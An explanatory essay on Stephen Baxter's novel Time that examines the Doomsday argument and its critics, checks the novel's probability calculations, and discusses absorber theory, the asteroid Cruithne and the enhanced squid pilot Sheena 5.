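# Stephen Baxter's Manifold: Time and the Doomsday argument

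## What is the Doomsday argument, and how did it reach the novel?

Stephen Baxter's *Time* (1999), titled *Manifold: Time* in American editions, is a science fiction novel about the extinction of humanity. It was nominated for the Arthur C. Clarke Award in 2000 and opens the Manifold trilogy, which continues with *Space* (2000) and *Origin* (2001). Vector (2021), the journal of the British Science Fiction Association, identifies the books' common subject as the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien intelligence when it seems likely to exist. The story begins in 2010, when Reid Malenfant, a failed astronaut turned entrepreneur, has rockets almost ready to fly in the California desert, with a genetically enhanced squid as pilot. According to the publisher's summary, HarperVoyager's *Time*, the mathematician Cornelius Taine then predicts that humans have just 200 years left, and Malenfant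 diverts the mission in the hope of saving humanity. Taine's prediction starts from the Doomsday argument, which uses probabilistic reasoning and which philosophers and physicists had been disputing in print for a decade when the novel appeared.

### How the argument works

The Doomsday argument starts from a person's birth rank, which is their place in the order of all human births. For anyone alive around the year 2000, that rank is about 60 billion. Nobody knows how many humans will eventually be born. If humanity dies out soon, a rank of 60 billion is unremarkable, because about a tenth of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity lasts for many more centuries and perhaps colonises the galaxy, we could easily be among the earliest 0.001 per cent, as the philosopher John Leslie writes in *Risking human extinction* (1999). Being that early would be surprising, and defenders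 of the argument take this as evidence against such a long future.

Bayes's rule measures how strong the evidence is, and it is easiest to understand with urns. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) imagines two urns that look identical. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A coin toss decides which urn to draw from, so the prior probability of having the small one, before any ball is drawn, is 50 per cent. Then ball number 7 is drawn. The chance of drawing a 7 is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the probability of having the small urn rises to 99.999 per cent. This updated figure is the posterior probability. Bayes's rule gives it by multiplying the prior of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis,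 then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. In the novel, Taine makes the same point with a box of balls.

Applying the urn rule to people requires assuming that a person's birth rank can stand in for the number on a ball. Bostrom calls this premise the self-sampling assumption. As the physicist Ken Olum (2000) explains in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, it tells each of us to treat our own position as a random pick from among all the observers there are. Those observers form the reference class, which here consists of all humans, past and future. (Drawing conclusions from one's own position as an observer is generally called anthropic reasoning.) Bostrom holds that the argument depends entirely on this premise, since everything after it is arithmetic. Olum rejects the conclusion because the argument ignores how much likelier one is to exist at all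 in a long-lived species.

Granted the assumption, the arithmetic is short. If N humans ever live, the chance of having any particular rank among them is 1/N. Take two hypotheses, a short human history with N_short people in total and a long one with N_long, and a rank low enough to occur in both. Bayes's rule then gives:

P(short | rank) = P(short) / [P(short) + P(long) × N_short/N_long]

P(short) and P(long) are the priors, and the left-hand side is the posterior probability of the short history. In Bostrom's example, the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and the smaller total has a prior of 5 per cent. The ratio of the totals is 1/1,000, so the posterior probability of an early end is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), or about 98 per cent.

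Any rank that both histories contain would have produced the same shift, so the figure of 60 billion only has to be smaller than 200 billion. The result depends on the prior and the ratio of the two totals. Someone who starts at even odds ends up giving the short history a 99.9 per cent chance. Someone who starts by giving it one chance in a thousand ends at about even odds, and someone who starts at one in a million ends at about one in a thousand. In practice, people spread their beliefs over many possible totals instead of two, but smaller totals still gain probability at the expense of larger ones.

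The argument claims less than its name suggests. It concerns the number of human births and doesn't identify what will end them. A reader who accepts it should think the threats Leslie lists, which range from nuclear and biological warfare to runaway greenhouse warming and nanotechnology, are worse than they seemed. Leslie, its most persistent advocate, still thought in 1999 that humans might well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries.

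Any calendar date, including Taine's, depends on a population forecast as well as a number of births, and the argument does not provide that forecast. If, as Bostrom supposes, the world's population levels out at 12 billion and people live for 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year. The 140 billion births still to come in the short history would then take a little over 900 years. With a population of 100 million, they would take more than 100,000 years.

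### Carter, Leslie and Gott

The novel calls the predicted extinction the "Carter catastrophe", after the physicist Brandon Carter, who introduced the term "anthropic principle" in 1974. *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983), a lecture that the Royal Society printed, does not contain the Doomsday argument, although it is the obvious place to look for Carter's version.

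There Carter compares two lengths of time. Evolution took about four billion years to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth, and a star like the Sun burns steadily for about ten billion. The two durations are unrelated, so it is odd that they are so close. Carter explains this by arguing that evolution normally takes far longer than any star burns steadily, and that we must live on one of the rare planets where it finished in time, because otherwise we would not be here to ask. Civilisations like ours should therefore be extremely rare. Malenfant gives a brief version of this argument in the speech that opens the novel, when he tells an audience that intelligence took so long to evolve in the Solar System that there will probably never be others.

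The lecture comes nearest to doomsday on its last page, in the printed discussion. W. H. McCrea, of the University of Sussex, remarked that a catastrophic event seemed essential to the scheme. Carter preferred the neutral word "cut-off" for the natural limits he meant, and said "catastrophe" would better suit something like a man-made ecological disaster. He added that such a disaster might well be discussed with reference to the anthropic principle, but had nothing directly to do with what he had just presented. This exchange is at most a hint of doomsday, and Carter's distinction between the two words is a little awkward for the novel's terminology.

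Carter explained the gap much later, in *Doomsday Revisited* (2022), written for his eightieth birthday. He recalls presenting the argument some forty years earlier at a meeting that Martin Rees organised (in Cambridge, as Carter remembers it). He did not publish it, he says, because the first version assumed that the population had always doubled about once a generation. If so, about as many people have ever lived as are alive now, roughly as many again should live in the future, and growth must stop within a few generations. He then learned from United Nations estimates that earlier doublings had taken far longer. The dead therefore outnumber the living by something like ten to one, which raises the expected number of future lives to the order of 100 billion. Taine's two centuries are closer to the version Carter abandoned than to the one he now defends, though this may be a coincidence.

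Leslie had heard rumours of the argument from the physicist Frank Tipler. Bostrom credits Leslie with the first clear published statement of it, in 1989. Leslie published more articles in 1990 and 1992, and then a book, *The End of the World* (1996). His guiding principle was that, without evidence to the contrary, one should think of one's own position as "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". He set this in a Bayesian framework, discussed at length the actual dangers that should determine the priors, and hoped that frightened readers would do something about those dangers.

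This account may not be faithful to Carter. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* argues that the familiar urn version is cruder than Carter's published methods would allow. The paper keeps the totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion and the even starting odds, but assumes we do not know how often species like ours die early, so our birth rank should first change our opinion about that rate. Our rank still makes an early end more likely, but the posterior probability in the paper's four examples is between 66 and 97 per cent, depending on the prior distribution over the rate, rather than 99.9 per cent. Carter left no text on doomsday from that period, so this too is a reconstruction, and the "Carter–Leslie" argument that most critics discuss is, strictly speaking, Leslie's.

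The astrophysicist Richard Gott arrived at a different version on his own and published it in *Nature* in 1993. Gott does without rival hypotheses about the size of the human race. He asks only how long a thing has lasted so far. If there is nothing special about the moment at which you observe it, then, as Gott explained in a popular account, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are seeing it in the middle 95 per cent of its life. At one extreme, 2.5 per cent of that life is over and the remaining 97.5 per cent is 39 times as long as the past. At the other extreme the proportions are reversed. Hence the formula, which holds with 95 per cent confidence:

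t_past / 39 < t_future < 39 × t_past

At 50 per cent confidence, the same reasoning predicts a future between a third and three times as long as the past. Gott's favourite illustration is the Berlin Wall, which he saw in 1969, when it was eight years old. The 50 per cent range for its future was from under three years to 24 years, and it came down 20 years later. For *Homo sapiens* he used an age of 200,000 years. That leaves us at least 5,100 more years but less than 7.8 million, he says in PBS's *J. Richard Gott III*. Measured in births instead of years, the formula gives between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion people still to come. Malenfant would have hated Gott's estimate that our chance of ever colonising the galaxy is about one in a billion. Gott chose that figure because a colonised galaxy would hold at least a billion times as many people as have lived so far.

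The two versions differ in whether they take other evidence into account. Leslie starts with a prior based on all the ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and other threats, then adjusts it for birth rank. Gott calculates a range for the future directly from past duration, without a prior. Bostrom thinks this is a fatal flaw, and gives the example of a terrorist who has already loaded explosives into a truck and will attack Stonehenge tonight. For anyone who knows about the truck, the monument's age is a poor guide to how long it will last. The criticism seems right. Gott's formula may be a reasonable first guess when we know only a thing's age, but we know a great deal more than that about humanity's prospects.

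### The route into the novel

The contents page of *Time* lists an afterword. In Ansible's *Time (Manifold 1)*, the critic David Langford reports that Baxter uses it to give his scientific sources, notes that people have seriously advanced the Doomsday argument, and ends with "The rest is fiction." A blogger's review, Logos con carne's *Stephen Baxter* (2020), also mentions a closing section on which of the book's ideas are real science. Neither reviewer says whether Baxter lists Leslie as a source, so a direct debt to him remains an inference.

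Leslie is a fairly likely source for Baxter's version of the argument. Carter had published nothing on doomsday, so Baxter must have taken the name for his catastrophe from someone else's account, and by 1999 Leslie had written more of those than anyone. But *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom, 1996) had also credited Carter, so Baxter could have found the name there. Fourmilab's *Manifold*, a 2012 online review, describes the novel's prediction as resting on "the Copernican principle and Bayesian inference". This combines Gott's vocabulary with Leslie's method, although the phrase is the reviewer's and may not be Baxter's. Leslie also lists among the threats to humanity a high-energy physics experiment that upsets a field filling all of space. This is vacuum decay, the collapse of space into a lower-energy state, and it is how the novel ends. Other people had written about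 that danger too, so the similarity only suggests that Baxter drew on Leslie.

Langford asked Baxter about the Doomsday argument and was relieved to learn that he did not take it seriously. Baxter was still worried about extinction. In a 1999 interview he called the next century "probably the bottleneck" and pointed to population, food production and water use, all of which seemed to him to be heading in the wrong direction. Those reasons belong in a prior estimate of the risk of extinction, and they do not depend on his birth rank.

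## How does the novel argue for extinction, and is the reasoning sound?

Taine makes his case to Malenfant and Malenfant's sceptical colleague Emma Stoney in the Manhattan office of Eschatology, Inc., the organisation he helped to found. He starts from the Copernican idea that Earth has no special place in space. He argues that we shouldn't expect a special place in time either, but a very long human future would put us among the very first humans. The argument takes only a few lines in Baxter's scene, and it confuses two ways of being typical. A randomly chosen moment of human history would probably fall when few people were alive, because the population was small for most of it, while a randomly chosen birth is more likely to fall in a crowded age. The philosopher Mark Greenberg draws this distinction in *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, his 1999 review of Leslie's book in the London Review of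 Books. Taine needs us to be typical in the order of births, and being typical in time would count against that.

### The box of balls

Taine then produces a sealed wooden box with a lever that releases one ball at a time. He promises that it holds either ten balls or a thousand, and that one has Malenfant's name on it. Malenfant refuses to guess the number without evidence. He presses the lever, finds his name on the third ball, and says at once that there are ten. Taine approves, mentions Bayes's rule, and calculates a two-thirds probability that Malenfant is right.

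He has miscalculated, at least on the natural reading. The chance that the name comes third is 1/10 with ten balls and 1/1,000 with a thousand. If the two numbers were equally likely beforehand, then:

P(ten | third) = (1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000) = 100/101

That is about 99 per cent. Counting the name turning up anywhere in the first three draws makes no difference, since the chances become 3/10 and 3/1,000 and their ratio is still 100. A prior of only 2 per cent for ten balls would give 67 per cent, close to two-thirds, but nothing in the scene shows that Baxter had such a prior in mind. Emma tries to work out the answer and understandably finds it counter-intuitive. The error weakens Taine's case, because the correct figure is far more persuasive than his.

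### From balls to people

Taine draws the growth of the human population up to the present on a screen and continues the curve in three ways. It keeps climbing as people leave the planet, levels out, or climbs a little further and crashes to zero. On the first two curves, most humans are still to be born. He expects Earth to stay habitable for another billion years, so even on the level curve, with births continuing at roughly the present rate of 130 million a year, we would be in the earliest millionth of humanity.

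Malenfant concludes that the crash is the only curve on which we would be reasonably likely to find ourselves here now. But this only compares how well the curves fit the evidence, and Taine never asks how probable a crash was to begin with. He calls it "overwhelmingly likely" that we would be alive about now *if* extinction were near, but he needs to show that extinction is likely to be near given that we are alive now. Greenberg illustrates how much these two kinds of probability can differ with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people. Someone chosen at random who tests positive still has less than a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

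The screen also leaves out a fourth curve, on which a much smaller population lasts for a very long time.

Taine's claim that a tenth of all humans ever born are alive now fits the older estimate of about 60 billion births. Demographers now put the total nearer 117 billion, which makes the 8 billion people alive today about 7 per cent of it. The correction changes little, because Taine tells Emma only that if the world ended tomorrow, one human in ten would share her bad luck, and one in fourteen is not much worse. With either figure, this shows only that an early end wouldn't make our position very unusual.

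### The window of 150 to 240 years

Malenfant asks when extinction will come. "Not earlier than 150 years from now," says Taine. "Not later than 240." Taine traces the method to Carter's Royal Society lecture, but the lecture does not contain it. He also says that Eschatology has combined various approaches with data from many disciplines. Langford's Ansible review calls the figure of 200 years "wisely unexplained". That description is fair, because neither Gott's version of the argument nor Leslie's comes close to producing the figure.

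Gott's formula is the easiest to test, since it needs no prior. If our place in the order of births is equally likely to be anywhere from first to last, the chance that fewer than F births remain is F/(P + F), where P is the number of births so far. With 117 billion births so far and 130 million more each year, this gives:

| Extinction within | Births still to come | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 150 years | 19.5 billion | 14% |
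| 200 years | 26 billion | 18% |
| 240 years | 31.2 billion | 21% |
| 900 years | 117 billion | 50% |

Taine's window therefore has a probability of about 7 per cent. Using the older total of 60 billion births raises that to 10 per cent, and the chance of extinction within 200 years to 30 per cent. Faster population growth would raise the window's probability more, but only to about a quarter even if births grew by 1 per cent every year until they reached more than ten times the present rate.

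Leslie's version cannot supply the dates either. Taking our birth rank into account multiplies the probability of each possible total number of humans, N, by 1/N. The total would be about 137 billion if the end came in 150 years and 148 billion if it came in 240, so birth rank raises the odds of the earlier date relative to the later one by less than 9 per cent. It favours an end tomorrow over both. Our place in the birth order gives no reason to think that the next 150 years are safe and the following 90 almost certainly fatal. Such a sudden change in risk has to come from the prior, for example from evidence of a danger that will first arise around 2160 and that hardly any species survives. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, the next chapter of his book, Bostrom notes that predicting doom within 200 years requires assumptions about how the risks will change, as well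 as a population forecast, and Taine gives neither.

The result also depends on which totals the prior allows. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the usual presentation allows only two, as Taine's box does. He suggests giving equal probability to every total from one up to some enormous number, say 10^100. With 117 billion births so far, birth rank then moves a great deal of probability towards small totals, but the chance of extinction within 200 years is still only about one in a thousand. Bostrom considers such flat priors implausible, because ordinary evidence makes totals of a few hundred billion much more likely than any equally wide range of astronomically large ones. Bostrom seems right, but Taine would still have to defend his own prior.

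Leslie (1996) was more cautious than Taine. In *The end is nigh*, he wrote that he first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, then raised it to 40 per cent after taking the argument into account. That multiplies the odds by about 13, compared with 1,000 in Bostrom's standard example.

Malenfant's first thought is to spread people across the Solar System. Taine tells him that this won't help, because the argument doesn't depend on any particular threat or on where humans live. But Taine is treating evidence as a cause. A low birth rank is a reason to doubt that humans will ever fill the Galaxy, but it doesn't stop a colony from surviving a disaster on Earth. If colonies make extinction less likely on ordinary grounds, the prior probability of extinction falls, and so does the posterior. Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* describes the astronomer Carl Sagan's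 view that settling other planets could decisively secure our future against global catastrophes, and nothing in Taine's reasoning contradicts it. A little later, when Malenfant says that avoiding the catastrophe must be impossible, Taine retreats and replies that it is "merely highly unlikely".

At the end of the meeting Malenfant asks how many balls were in the box, and Taine only smiles. The correct arithmetic shows there were almost certainly ten. With a thousand, Malenfant would probably have pressed the lever hundreds of times. Someone could still open the box and count, but that check isn't possible in the human case.

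### Emma Stoney's objections

Emma says the box is a bad analogy. It holds a fixed number of balls, while the number of future humans is not yet determined and might even be infinite.

Leslie took the point about an open future seriously. A draw tells us something about a box because the box already has definite contents. If the world is indeterministic, there may be no fact yet about how many people will live. In *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument*, Leslie (2008) concedes that reasoning of this sort may then be unable to support a strongly pessimistic conclusion, and he had already written in 1999 that the world probably is indeterministic. Bostrom disagrees in a footnote to *The Doomsday Argument* but gives no reason. His view that the probabilities are degrees of belief, not physical chances, could supply one, since people can be just as unsure about an unsettled number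 as about a hidden one. Even so, the argument's chief advocate partly agrees with Emma, and his concession seriously weakens Taine's case because Taine claims near-certainty.

An infinite total is harder to deal with. The 1/N chance of any particular rank shrinks towards zero as N grows, so applying Bayes's rule mechanically would rule out an infinite future, however good the evidence for one. Leslie accepts that the argument may break down for infinite sequences, and Bostrom finds it unclear what the argument would amount to if every observer were "infinitely early". Taine could have replied that the total is finite by his own account, since he has just told Malenfant that the universe will run out of usable energy and that humanity must eventually die out.

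Emma also asks how anyone can make predictions about people who do not exist yet, when we know nothing of their nature, powers or choices. The calculation does not need those facts, since it uses only the number of people. A better, related objection is that nobody drew us at random from a pool that includes them. Greenberg identifies two conditions that make a draw informative in the way Taine needs. Every ball must have an equal chance of being drawn, and the ball drawn must have been certain to be in the box however many balls the box held. Taine guarantees both when he promises a random draw and a ball with Malenfant's name on it. No one has guaranteed that you would have been born in a short human history as well as in a long one. *Do Doomsday's Proponents Think We Were Born Yesterday?* (2002) likewise denies that being born is enough like having one's name drawn from an urn.

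Bostrom answers that the self-sampling assumption is a rule for forming degrees of belief and does not require a real lottery or, as he puts it, a "time-travelling stochastic stork". But he admits a gap. Before Malenfant presses the lever, he doesn't know when his name will come up, so he can say in advance how likely each position is. We have never been ignorant of our birth rank in that way. Bostrom tries to imagine such ignorance by supposing that humans might be one of a million intelligent species, so that we wouldn't know our rank among all observers. This fails because we would still know our rank among humans. He leaves the gap unresolved, and sceptics can use it.

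Langford objects to the argument itself on the grounds that any future containing humanity requires someone to be here now. This is true, but it does not refute the argument. Bostrom discusses a similar case, in which a Cro-Magnon man uses the argument and gets the future of his species badly wrong. Bostrom answers that if all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth ever to live, 90 per cent of them will be right. Someone has to be early, but that doesn't make it reasonable for each person to assume that they are the one. Langford's summary, in which extinction simply "is coming sooner rather than later", leaves out the prior, but it is a fair description of what Taine, the novel's mathematician, says, because he leaves it out too.

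### Does our existence cancel the shift?

Greenberg's condition about the pool leads to a stronger objection, which Emma doesn't raise. Suppose Taine changes his game. A thousand people, including Malenfant, each have a ball with their name on it, and the box holds either all thousand balls or ten that Taine picked from them at random. If the box holds ten, the chance that Malenfant's ball is among them is 1/100, and the chance that it is there and comes out third is 1/100 × 1/10, or 1/1,000. The chance that it comes out third from the full box is also 1/1,000. Finding his name on the third ball therefore gives him no evidence about how many balls the box holds, and the odds stay even.

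If a long human history gives each of us more chances to exist, this offsets the surprise of being early. The self-indication assumption generalises this idea by treating one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Our existence then multiplies the weight of a history with N people by N, and our birth rank multiplies it by 1/N, which leaves the prior unchanged. The philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks first raised an objection of this kind in 1992, and Kopf, Krtous and Page showed in 1994 that the cancellation is exact. Olum later defended the assumption at length. If this objection is right, Taine can base his forecast only on the dangers he mentions, such as asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war.

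Bostrom replies with the story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. One implies a trillion trillion observers in the universe, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to test which is correct when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more probable. The self-indication assumption seems to imply this, and it also makes an infinite universe certain if there was any chance of one to begin with. Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion, according to *Preprint archive*, an annotated list of papers on the debate. In *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) reject the assumption but still consider the Doomsday argument inconclusive.

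*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) raises another problem with the self-indication assumption, which leads us to expect a universe crowded with civilisations, although astronomers have found no sign of any others. The paper suggests that the assumption's supporters need something that suppresses observers, and that this tacitly favours the paper's own model of destructive "infections". If Malenfant used the assumption to escape Taine's conclusion, he could therefore face another cosmic danger.

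### Who counts as human?

Taine includes "our engineered descendants" in the human total, and Malenfant imagines most of them as cyborgs in an interstellar empire. The forecast depends on whether such beings belong in the reference class. If they don't, our low birth rank could equally mean that people like us will turn into something else before many more are born.

Leslie thought we could choose the reference class to suit the question, provided that we adjusted the prior to match, but Bostrom's counterexamples in *The Doomsday Argument* are hard to answer. If you count only people born on the same day as you or later, you are bound to be near the front and should expect the end very soon. Another possible class is everyone who knows that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. If that class dies out exactly when humanity does, counting its members gives a different probability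 for the date of extinction than counting all humans, even from the same prior.

Knowing about alien civilisations could cancel the Doomsday argument's effect. Suppose we knew of a million civilisations that each produced 200 billion people and a million that each produced 200 trillion. Most observers would live in the large ones, so being human would raise the odds that ours was large by a factor of a thousand. Being among the first 200 billion humans would lower those odds by the same factor, returning us to the prior. Suspecting that aliens exist isn't enough for this, and Malenfant thinks there are probably none.

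Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, think that the choice of class matters much less than Bostrom supposes. Their method considers everything a person knows, including birth rank, and multiplies the probability that such a person exists by the probability of selecting them from everyone in the class. Only one place in the birth order fits the description, so a longer history does not make that person more likely to exist. The probability of selection is 1/N, with no factor of N to cancel it, so the Doomsday argument still holds. In a broader class, such as the whole genus *Homo*, a person has a larger birth rank and the class therefore has a longer expected future, but Brewer and colleagues treat this as the answer to a different question. They maintain that the choice of class does not change the substantive conclusions as long as the class is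 large enough for the question. They offer intuitive arguments and leave the formal theory for later, so Bostrom's DNA example still needs a detailed answer.

The statistician Radford Neal has a rival method that omits the 1/N factor. It rules out totals smaller than our birth rank and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Neal objects that including the factor would lead some people to peculiar conclusions. For example, the last survivor of a worldwide calamity would have some reason to think that few people had lived before her. Brewer and colleagues accept this result but argue that leaving the factor out is worse. Without it, on one set of priors, a prisoner who had never left her cell could conclude from her own existence, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

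Taine tells Emma that his argument is "impossible to prove, but hard to refute". That description is still fair in 2026 for the shift towards smaller totals of humans who will ever live, but not for his extinction dates. Brewer and colleagues, who defend the shift, call it "relatively modest" and expect it to have little effect on anyone who already has strong evidence about the future.

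## What do the characters do once they believe the prediction?

Malenfant stops planning to mine an asteroid and starts trying to detect messages from the future. Taine persuades him at the same meeting, with what he calls "a little more dubious logic". If humans do find a way past the catastrophe, Taine argues, the survivors would know how great the danger had been and "would surely try to send us a message". Since the future of the species might depend on that message, he says, people in 2010 should make every effort to detect it. He adds that it hardly matters how they try, because their descendants will know from history what sort of receiver they built and can aim at it.

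The weakest step in Taine's argument is the claim that survivors would surely send a message. It assumes that they could, but Taine gives no physical reason to think that a signal can travel into the past. The survivors' motive is also doubtful, because if they exist, humanity has already survived, and no warning can improve on that. At most, they might send one because their records show that one arrived.

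Taine has a stronger argument when he says that it makes sense to listen, since a receiver costs little compared with what is at stake. But Malenfant could hear nothing for years and learn almost nothing about whether Taine is right. If humanity has a 5 per cent chance of surviving, and survivors have one chance in a thousand of being able and willing to reach a receiver in 2010, then hearing nothing lowers the estimated chance of survival only to 4.995 per cent.

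Emma mutters that she has always hated stories about time paradoxes. The novel contains a good example of such a paradox. According to Langford's Ansible review, Taine eventually sends the transmission that he and Malenfant had puzzled over. If he sends what he remembers receiving, nobody ever has to work out what the message should contain.

### The Feynman radio

The receiver is a "Feynman radio", named after the physicist Richard Feynman. In the 1940s Feynman and his doctoral supervisor, John Wheeler, developed absorber theory, which Fourmilab's review lists among the real science in the novel. The theory uses an odd feature of the equations of electromagnetism.

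Those equations have two kinds of solution for the waves associated with a moving charge. As Hubert and Sebens (2022), in *Absorbing the Arrow of Electromagnetic Radiation*, explain, the "retarded" solution links the field at a given place and time *t* to what a charge at distance *d* was doing earlier. The "advanced" solution links it to what the charge will do later. With c as the speed of light, the two times are:

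retarded: t − d/c

advanced: t + d/c

If someone shakes a charge, the retarded solution describes waves that spread out from it afterwards, like ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. The advanced solution describes waves that close in on the charge beforehand and reach it just as it moves. Physicists usually discard the advanced solution because we almost never see converging waves. Even if we did, they would not have to come from the future. Hubert and Sebens point out that a converging wave can be the effect of the same wave a moment earlier, when it was more spread out.

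Wheeler and Feynman kept both solutions. In their theory a charge acts half through retarded waves and half through advanced ones. The retarded half travels until some distant matter absorbs it. This sets the charges in the absorber moving, and their own advanced waves run back in time and reach the source at the moment it first moved. Adding the source's waves to the absorber's response gives:

½(retarded + advanced) + ½(retarded − advanced) = retarded

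The advanced waves cancel and leave ordinary light, so there is nothing for a radio to pick up. In *Advanced Waves Detected*, a column for the science fiction magazine *Analog*, the physicist John Cramer (2022) writes that the theory makes the same predictions as conventional electromagnetism unless some of the radiation is never absorbed. A trace of the advanced waves might remain only in that case.

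The radio astronomer Bruce Partridge looked for such a trace and reported his result in *Absorber Theory of Radiation and the Future of the Universe* (*Nature*, 1973). As Raju describes the design in *On Time. VB* (1992), a horn antenna beamed microwaves alternately into open space and into an absorbing cover 20 wavelengths away. If the distant universe failed to absorb part of the beam, the antenna should have needed slightly less power when it faced the sky. The average reduction was −1.1 ± 1.6 parts in a billion, which is indistinguishable from zero. Partridge concluded that either his analysis of the theory was wrong or the universe will absorb all but a billionth of such radiation.

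Raju's rival theory predicts a small negative value, and he finds one in the readings from the two most sensitive detector settings. But both readings are within two standard errors of zero.

Partridge's experiment may have been unable to detect advanced waves even if they exist. A reply to Partridge, *Effect of a local absorber in absorber theory*, argues that a stationary cover near the antenna should make no difference to the power, however much the universe absorbs. Davies (1975), in *On recent experiments to detect advanced radiation*, argues that the far side of the Earth would have absorbed any advanced waves. If either is right, Partridge's result is not evidence for or against advanced waves.

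Cramer thinks someone has since detected advanced waves. In 2017 Darko Bajlo, a retired Croatian military surveillance specialist, reported radio pulses that reached an antenna 4.3 metres away about 14 nanoseconds before the transmitter sent them. Bajlo did not publish this in a refereed journal, and one American investigator with good equipment could not reproduce it. Another investigator says he has reproduced it but has not published his results. Cramer calls the case compelling, but he has an interest in it because his interpretation of quantum mechanics relies on advanced waves. Schmidt and Newman searched for such pulses in 1980 and found none.

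Even if Bajlo is right, Malenfant would still be far from having a working radio. The early pulse weakened as the antenna moved further away, and at 18 metres it was only 60 nanoseconds ahead. Cramer suggests sending pulses round a ring of relays, gaining a microsecond with each lap. A message from two centuries in the future would need about six million billion laps, and it could not arrive before somebody had built the ring.

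Langford complains that a Feynman radio carrying real information "doesn't sit well with the relativistic paradigm invoked elsewhere" in the novel. In relativity no signal outruns light, but anyone with a radio to the past could beat light to any destination by sending a message back a year and letting it travel normally from there. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Time Radio*, an entry signed with Langford's initials, compares the device with the one in Gregory Benford's *Timescape* (1980). Benford's scientists use tachyons, hypothetical particles that travel faster than light. According to the entry, both novelists ignore the physics that rules out sending information back in time.

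### A companion, not a moon

The message directs Malenfant to Cruithne, a real asteroid about five kilometres across. Cruithne orbits the Sun on a path tilted about 20 degrees to Earth's and so elongated that it crosses the orbits of Venus, Earth and Mars. It is remote, but HarperVoyager's summary of the novel is wrong to call it Earth's "recently discovered – and very remote – second moon".

Astronomers in Australia discovered the asteroid Cruithne in 1986, but nobody noticed anything special about its orbit for another decade. Then Wiegert, Innanen and Mikkola (1997), in *An asteroidal companion to the Earth*, used computer simulations to show that Earth's gravity keeps its orbit around the Sun in step with ours. They called it a companion but "not a satellite of our planet per se". Wiegert also explains in the University of Western Ontario's *Near-Earth Asteroid 3753 Cruithne Frequently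 Asked Questions* that it shares Earth's orbit instead of circling Earth.

On their web page about the asteroid, Wiegert and colleagues compare this kind of orbit to a car and a truck on a circular track. The truck, which is Earth, keeps to the middle lane at a steady speed. The car drives faster in the inside lane until it catches up with the truck, then moves to the outside lane, slows down and drops back. Eventually the truck catches up with the car, which moves inside again and pulls away. Cruithne changes lanes about every 385 years, most recently around 1900 and next around 2285. For an observer circling the Sun with the Earth, it also traces a kidney-bean-shaped loop every year. It never comes nearer to Earth than about 15 million kilometres, or 40 times the distance to the Moon.

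Baxter's novel used the discovery only two years after the *Nature* paper appeared. He invented the glowing blue ring, a gateway through time, that his characters find on the far side of Cruithne.

### Sheena 5

Malenfant sends his enhanced squid, Sheena 5, to investigate. The marine scientist Dan Ystebo has trained her to pilot the mission. When news gets out that Bootstrap prefers an animal to a computer, shares in IBM, Microsoft and several newer computing firms fall sharply. According to a news bulletin, analysts wonder whether the industry's reputation for overpriced, unreliable products is finally hurting it.

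That is only the analysts' guess, and there are simpler reasons for using a squid. Langford counts astronauts among the expenses Malenfant has cut, and the blogger at Logos con carne points out that Bootstrap can send squid on missions they won't return from. A reader on BookWyrm also recalls Baxter writing that squid are inherently better suited to space travel than humans (*Review of 'Manifold: time'*).

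Ystebo has told Sheena that she must not mate. In a passage from her point of view, a male with a torn tentacle courts her anyway. He turns bright silver on the side facing his rivals, to warn them off, and a soothing grey-black on the side facing her. She remembers the mission and knows she should swim away, but lets him place his sperm among the roots of her arms. Even then she can choose whether to store it. Ystebo has told her that she is different from other squid and has human goals. Lonely, and angry with the humans who did this to her, she deliberately defies them and draws it inside. Nobody at Bootstrap realises that she is pregnant when she leaves. Langford mentions the scandal that follows.

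Sheena is also trying to hold on to her place in the shoal. The novel's squid have songs of light and dance that are older than whales and even fish. The songs make each squid aware that it belongs to a line running from the ancient seas into a future it can't comprehend. Sheena will live for one summer, or two at most, and expects never to know her young. This doesn't trouble her, because her life matters as a single scale matters to a fish.

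Taine's argument, which also places each life in an immense series, would have misled Sheena. She is the first squid able to understand such things, so if she counted only squid with minds like hers, she would expect few of them ever to exist. Instead, her descendants build a growing colony on Cruithne and, Langford reports, spread throughout the asteroid belt over the next two centuries and mine Jupiter for fuel. Sheena is a more sympathetic example of the mistake Bostrom's Cro-Magnon man would make, though neither example refutes the argument.

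The Eden League, an activist group, thinks it was wrong to give minds to squid. One member, on trial for trying to drop a mine on the laboratory at Key Largo, tells the judge that the real cruelty is that humans have "inflicted on these squid an awareness of mortality", not that they experiment on squid or put them to work. The League wants to restore the squid to innocence. It is also developing a way to suppress the higher functions of the human brain, on the grounds that intelligence has been of no real evolutionary advantage.

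The League's remedy is absurd, but its charge is serious. Judging by Sheena's own thoughts, the League seems right that the enhancement has harmed her but wrong about how. She knows how short her life will be, but she believes that every squid has always understood this at some level deeper than the mind, and she finds consolation in the shoal. Her grief comes from being cut off from the others.

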